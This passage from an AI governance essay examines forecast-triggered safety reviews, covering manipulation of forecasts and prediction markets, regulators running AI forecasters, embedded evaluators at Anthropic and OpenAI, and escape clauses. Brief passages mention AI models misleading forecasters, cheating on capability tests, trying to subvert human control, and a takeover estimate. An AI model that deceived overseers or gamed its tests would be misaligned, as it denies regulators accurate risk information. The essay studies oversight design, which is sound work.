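Forecasters who believe the probability is 12% but report 9% therefore worsen their expected score by only 0.03², or 0.0009. For that loss to outweigh the cost of a $20 million review, their bonuses would have to be worth about $22 billion per point of Brier score. The bias would also be hard to detect quickly from their record. Out of 100 such forecasts, about 12 crossings would occur instead of the predicted nine, a difference that could easily be chance. The bias would become fairly clear only after around 400 forecasts, or 33 years of monthly ones.

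A better remedy is to use forecasters who lose nothing when a review starts. The company could give outsiders a majority on the panel and fix their pay for several years in advance. But the outsiders would still depend on staff for unpublished results, and if staff left out one worrying result, the forecast could be lower even if everyone on the panel was honest.

Outside forecasters also have incentives that can bias their forecasts. Someone who predicts a disaster may attract interviews and speaking invitations, while someone who hopes for more work from the company may prefer to be reassuring. Keeping individual answers confidential removes the publicity a dramatic forecast could bring, but it also makes it harder for the public to learn whose forecasts to trust. Paying forecasters for accuracy helps with questions that resolve often, but very little with the chance of a catastrophe, because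 those forecasts may never be scored.

Anyone with money at stake in the review could try to manipulate a prediction market. Suppose informed traders think a contract is worth 12 cents, and a company sells 100,000 contracts at 9 cents to keep the price below a 10-cent trigger. The company loses $3,000 on average and $91,000 at worst, far less than the $20 million a review would cost. A rival could push the price up just as cheaply to burden the company with a review it doesn't need. In a busy market, other traders would profit by correcting the price, so subsidising trade would help, as would using a monthly average price. Banning the company's employees from trading would also help, but it would exclude the people most likely to know the right price.

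A known trigger also encourages companies to stay just below it. A company might hold a model at a measured 39 hours, or persuade its panel that 9% is as reasonable as 11%. To discourage this, a regulator could keep the exact trigger secret, for instance by drawing a new level between 5% and 15% at random each quarter and revealing it afterwards. Lowering a forecast from 12% to 9% would then cut the chance of a review from 70% to 40%, rather than from 100% to zero as with a fixed 10% trigger. But a genuine 12% forecast would sometimes fail to start a review, and companies couldn't plan for reviews. Staged triggers reduce the temptation more simply, since crossing the lowest one leads only to some extra tests.

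A company that writes its own threshold can set it where it is least inconvenient. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, proposes that national or international standards bodies define a common list of precursor capabilities for all companies to use. Outsiders could then compare companies and check whether a model had crossed a threshold. But such bodies work by consensus among industry, government and researchers, so their definitions may arrive late, and the companies would help write them.

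Abaluck argues that if companies become more cautious in order to lower the forecast and stay below a trigger, the rule is working as intended. A company that gives up a risky training method, for example, has made a crossing less likely. Trying to stay below a trigger is harmful when it lowers the forecast without reducing the danger.

### Abaluck's regulator

Abaluck's June 2026 proposal assigns these roles in more detail than most, though it is only a short outline. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasters with the read-only access to laboratories' internal records described earlier. The regulator would use a dashboard to follow the forecasters' estimates of how likely dangerous events would be if current plans went ahead.

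When a probability reached a preset level, the regulator would have to step in. It would usually respond with the pause, audit and restart condition described earlier. Companies above a certain size or capability would need authorisation for any training run or release whose forecast risk was too high. Companies could run a pilot themselves, but he believes they have too little incentive to reduce the gravest risks, so the final system has to be external.

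The main attraction of an AI forecaster is its combination of access and speed. It could detect an unexpected jump halfway through a training run and revise its estimate the same day, without consulting the developer's managers or needing another person's approval.

Independence is harder to achieve. Abaluck wants forecasters built on models from different developers, and he would not tell the laboratories which ones the regulator uses. But the most capable models come from the regulated companies, so an agency that wants the best forecasters would have only a few suppliers, each with an interest in how strictly the agency treats its rivals. To stop a Claude model from passing OpenAI's code to Anthropic, for example, the regulator would run the forecasters in a secure environment with no outgoing network connection. AI models might also mislead the forecasters, a risk that Abaluck's precautions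 reduce but probably can't eliminate.

The AI systems would have to perform well against human forecasters before the regulator relied on them. In Abaluck's analysis of ForecastBench data, the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and still worse than superforecasters. A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The AI systems did not have a laboratory's private data in either comparison, so there is still no direct evidence for the advantage the proposal most depends on.

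Abaluck expects some companies to hide information, and he proposes severe penalties for deliberate concealment that seriously weakens oversight. These include large fines, loss of permission to train or release advanced models, and criminal charges. Regular audits would check that the forecasters were receiving complete information. A fine deters concealment only if

chance of detection × fine > gain from concealment

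If auditors catch one case in five, the fine has to exceed $100 million to deter a company from avoiding a $20 million review, and $5 billion to deter it from avoiding a pause that would cost $1 billion. Large companies might treat even fines that large as a business risk, which is a good argument for making permission to train models depend on honesty. But if the penalties for hiding results are harsh, a company may also decide not to run a test that could produce worrying ones. Abaluck would require companies to keep records that auditors can check, and a regulator would probably need to specify the tests as well.

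The largest gap in the proposal is the threshold. Abaluck gives one firm figure, a 10% risk of extinction within a year, and nearly everyone would want a regulator to act well before that. A lower figure would be hard to defend. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, puts the chance that AI systems take control from humans at about 50% if developers build them as fast as they can. But he says any such figure is subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or set of comparable past events can supply one. A company facing a costly pause would therefore have good grounds to challenge both the forecast and the trigger level. Its grounds would be weaker if the forecast concerned a narrow capability and led only to a review.

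Abaluck also doesn't specify how the regulator should combine the AI forecasters' answers when they disagree, or who could suspend the trigger if a forecaster malfunctioned. A pilot in which the trigger started safety reviews instead of pauses could settle both points with fairly little disruption.

### Weaker powers for government

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, prefers to redirect AI research rather than stop it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe what governments should do if they ever need to slow AI development. Governments would first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

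Under this approach, a company could keep its staff and computers busy, so it would have less reason to hide that it had crossed a threshold than if it faced a pause. Deciding which research is risky would be difficult. A better method for supervising AI agents, for instance, might make automated research safer but also allow a company to automate more of it. Forecasts could help, because a company that expects to cross a threshold in three months has time to plan other work for its researchers.

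Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They recommend only policies that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous. They also want to avoid creating a regulator whose powers others could easily misuse. A forecast-triggered review meets the first condition fairly well, but it meets the second only if the official who starts the review can't also dictate its result.

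Governments can't check forecasts without information that companies now keep private. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about their progress in automating research, but they would limit legally required public disclosure mainly to how companies manage the risks. They describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that would require companies to report confidentially on catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A regulator could use these reports to question a low forecast.

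Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out several options for limiting a regulator's discretion. Under one, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, or on a finding by the company or an independent evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency's own assessment of risk would not be enough. An official who saw the forecast on a dashboard like Abaluck's pass 10% might then have no power to respond.

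This option would protect companies from a hostile or careless official, but it would make the evaluator's finding decisive, so companies would have a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment would be an improvement if there were enough qualified evaluators.

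### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The main argument for this access, given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that outsiders who test only a finished model are too late to catch failures that arise during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

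Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a team from METR this kind of access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company compared the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or end their access.

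OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's terms at OpenAI. METR's terms are as reported by Clubic and by NDTV in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Apollo's come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

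| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
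| Publication | No company veto on findings | Findings from conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or separate evidence |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

METR has the broader role, although Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture off limits. At OpenAI, the other assessors also have narrow tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and that Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

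Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, considers the assessors credible but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

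Contact with staff is particularly important for forecasting because an engineer may know that a training run is going unusually well weeks before anyone writes a report about it. OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, and two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, leaving evaluators to rely on the documents managers give them.

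Money can also weaken independence. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory they have other significant business with. Nonprofits that use their own funds avoid this conflict, but they may not be able to afford large teams for long.

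The tasks announced so far concern models and safeguards, not capability forecasts. Adding forecasts would be fairly simple. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by developers. One such claim could be that a model has less than a 10% chance of crossing a threshold within 90 days. Even an evaluator with no special forecasting skill could check whether the panel had seen the latest results. The evaluator might still have to keep the most important evidence out of the published report, as METR did in its October assessment of Anthropic.

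### Rules and discretion

Someone has to decide how closely to follow the forecast once it reaches the trigger level. Economists have debated a similar question about central banks since Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published *Rules Rather than Discretion* in 1977. The paper showed that a policymaker who chooses the best action at every moment can end up worse off than one who follows a fixed rule, even if both have the same goals.

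One of their examples concerns houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. The announcement fails because people can see that once enough houses exist, the government will have a good reason to protect them. They build the houses, and the government pays for the defences.

A developer's promise to hold safety reviews can fail in the same way. Suppose the promise wins $30 million of business from cautious customers. The company would bear only a tenth of a $400 million loss, and a review would avert half of that loss. When the forecast reaches 10%, a review therefore saves the company an average of $2 million but costs it $20 million. The company ends up $12 million ahead if it keeps the promise and $30 million ahead if it breaks it after the customers have signed. Customers who foresee this won't sign, so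 the company gains nothing. It would benefit from facing a penalty of more than $18 million for breaking the promise, because customers could then expect it to hold the review.

Anthropic has faced this kind of pressure more than once. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company promised in 2023 to define the ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without the detailed ASL-4 warning tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The revision may have been reasonable, but a promise gives the public little protection if the company can revise it before it becomes burdensome. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its pledge to pause is a more serious example.

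The case for discretion is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. Milton Friedman wanted central banks to expand the money supply at a fixed rate each year. In the 1980s, the relationship between money and spending became unstable in several countries, and central banks abandoned their money growth targets. An AI company could have the same trouble with a 40-hour threshold if models learned to cheat on the tests, or if a software error like METR's raised every measured time horizon.

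A rule can respond to new evidence without leaving the decision entirely to the people in charge. The economist John Taylor suggested one for interest rates in 1993:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

All the figures are percentages, and the output gap is how far the economy is above or below its normal capacity. If inflation is 1% and output is 6% below normal, the formula gives an interest rate of −0.5%, which many central banks have been unable or unwilling to set. Taylor didn't want officials to follow the formula mechanically. It is useful because everyone can see how far officials depart from it and ask why. A forecast trigger has the same advantage. If a rule requires a review when the forecast reaches 10%, a company that skips the review at 12% has visibly broken the rule.

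Another solution is for a company to give the power to cancel reviews to people who care more about safety than its managers do. Kenneth Rogoff proposed a similar arrangement for monetary policy in 1985. He suggested putting it in the hands of someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does, to offset the temptation to let prices rise. People chosen this way would sometimes insist on a review that most others thought unnecessary, but an unnecessary review does far less harm than an unnecessary pause.

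### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets someone depart from the rule in stated circumstances. A company might need one if hackers were attacking hospitals and its newest model could find the flaws they were using. Waiting 90 days for a review could do more harm than releasing the model to a few trusted defenders.

The economist Susanne Lohmann argued in 1992 that a government should be able to overrule its central bank, but only with a penalty large enough to discourage it in ordinary times. In the example above, the company gains $18 million by skipping a review. If it had to pay $50 million for each override, it would skip only reviews that cost it more than $52 million. A review might cost that much because it caused a delay during an emergency, or during a rival's product launch. The company would pay the fee in either case, so someone other than its managers has to judge the reason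 for the override.

British law shows how to limit when an override can be used and how long it lasts. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can by order give the Bank directions on monetary policy, but only if the public interest and extreme economic circumstances require it. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* suggests a similar limit on emergency action against a dangerous model. An agency could act before a court ruled, but its measures would end after a set period unless the court upheld them.

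By comparison, the clauses that let AI companies relax their safeguards because of a dangerous rival are loose. The company itself usually judges whether the condition holds, and its exception may last as long as the rival's behaviour does. For the 40-hour rule, a stricter clause might have these terms:

| Question | Cancelling or postponing a review | Ordering an extra review |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do it? | The board and an outside trust, acting together | The head of safety, the trust or the regulator, acting alone |
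| On what grounds? | Delay would cause serious harm to the public | Any stated safety concern |
| For how long? | 30 days, with one renewal if the regulator agrees | Until the review is complete |
| What must they publish? | The forecast, the reason and the names of those who approved it, within a week | The reason, when the review ends |

These terms are illustrative. They make it easier to add a review than to avoid one, because a missed danger can do far more harm than an unnecessary review. They could let a nervous official order one review after another, so the rule might limit each person to ordering two a year.

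Publishing the reason for an override can be difficult in a real emergency. If the company explained that it needed its model to repair a particular flaw, attackers would learn where to look. It could give the full explanation to the regulator at once and publish it after engineers had fixed the flaw. The company should still announce immediately that it has used the clause, so that outsiders can question the override.
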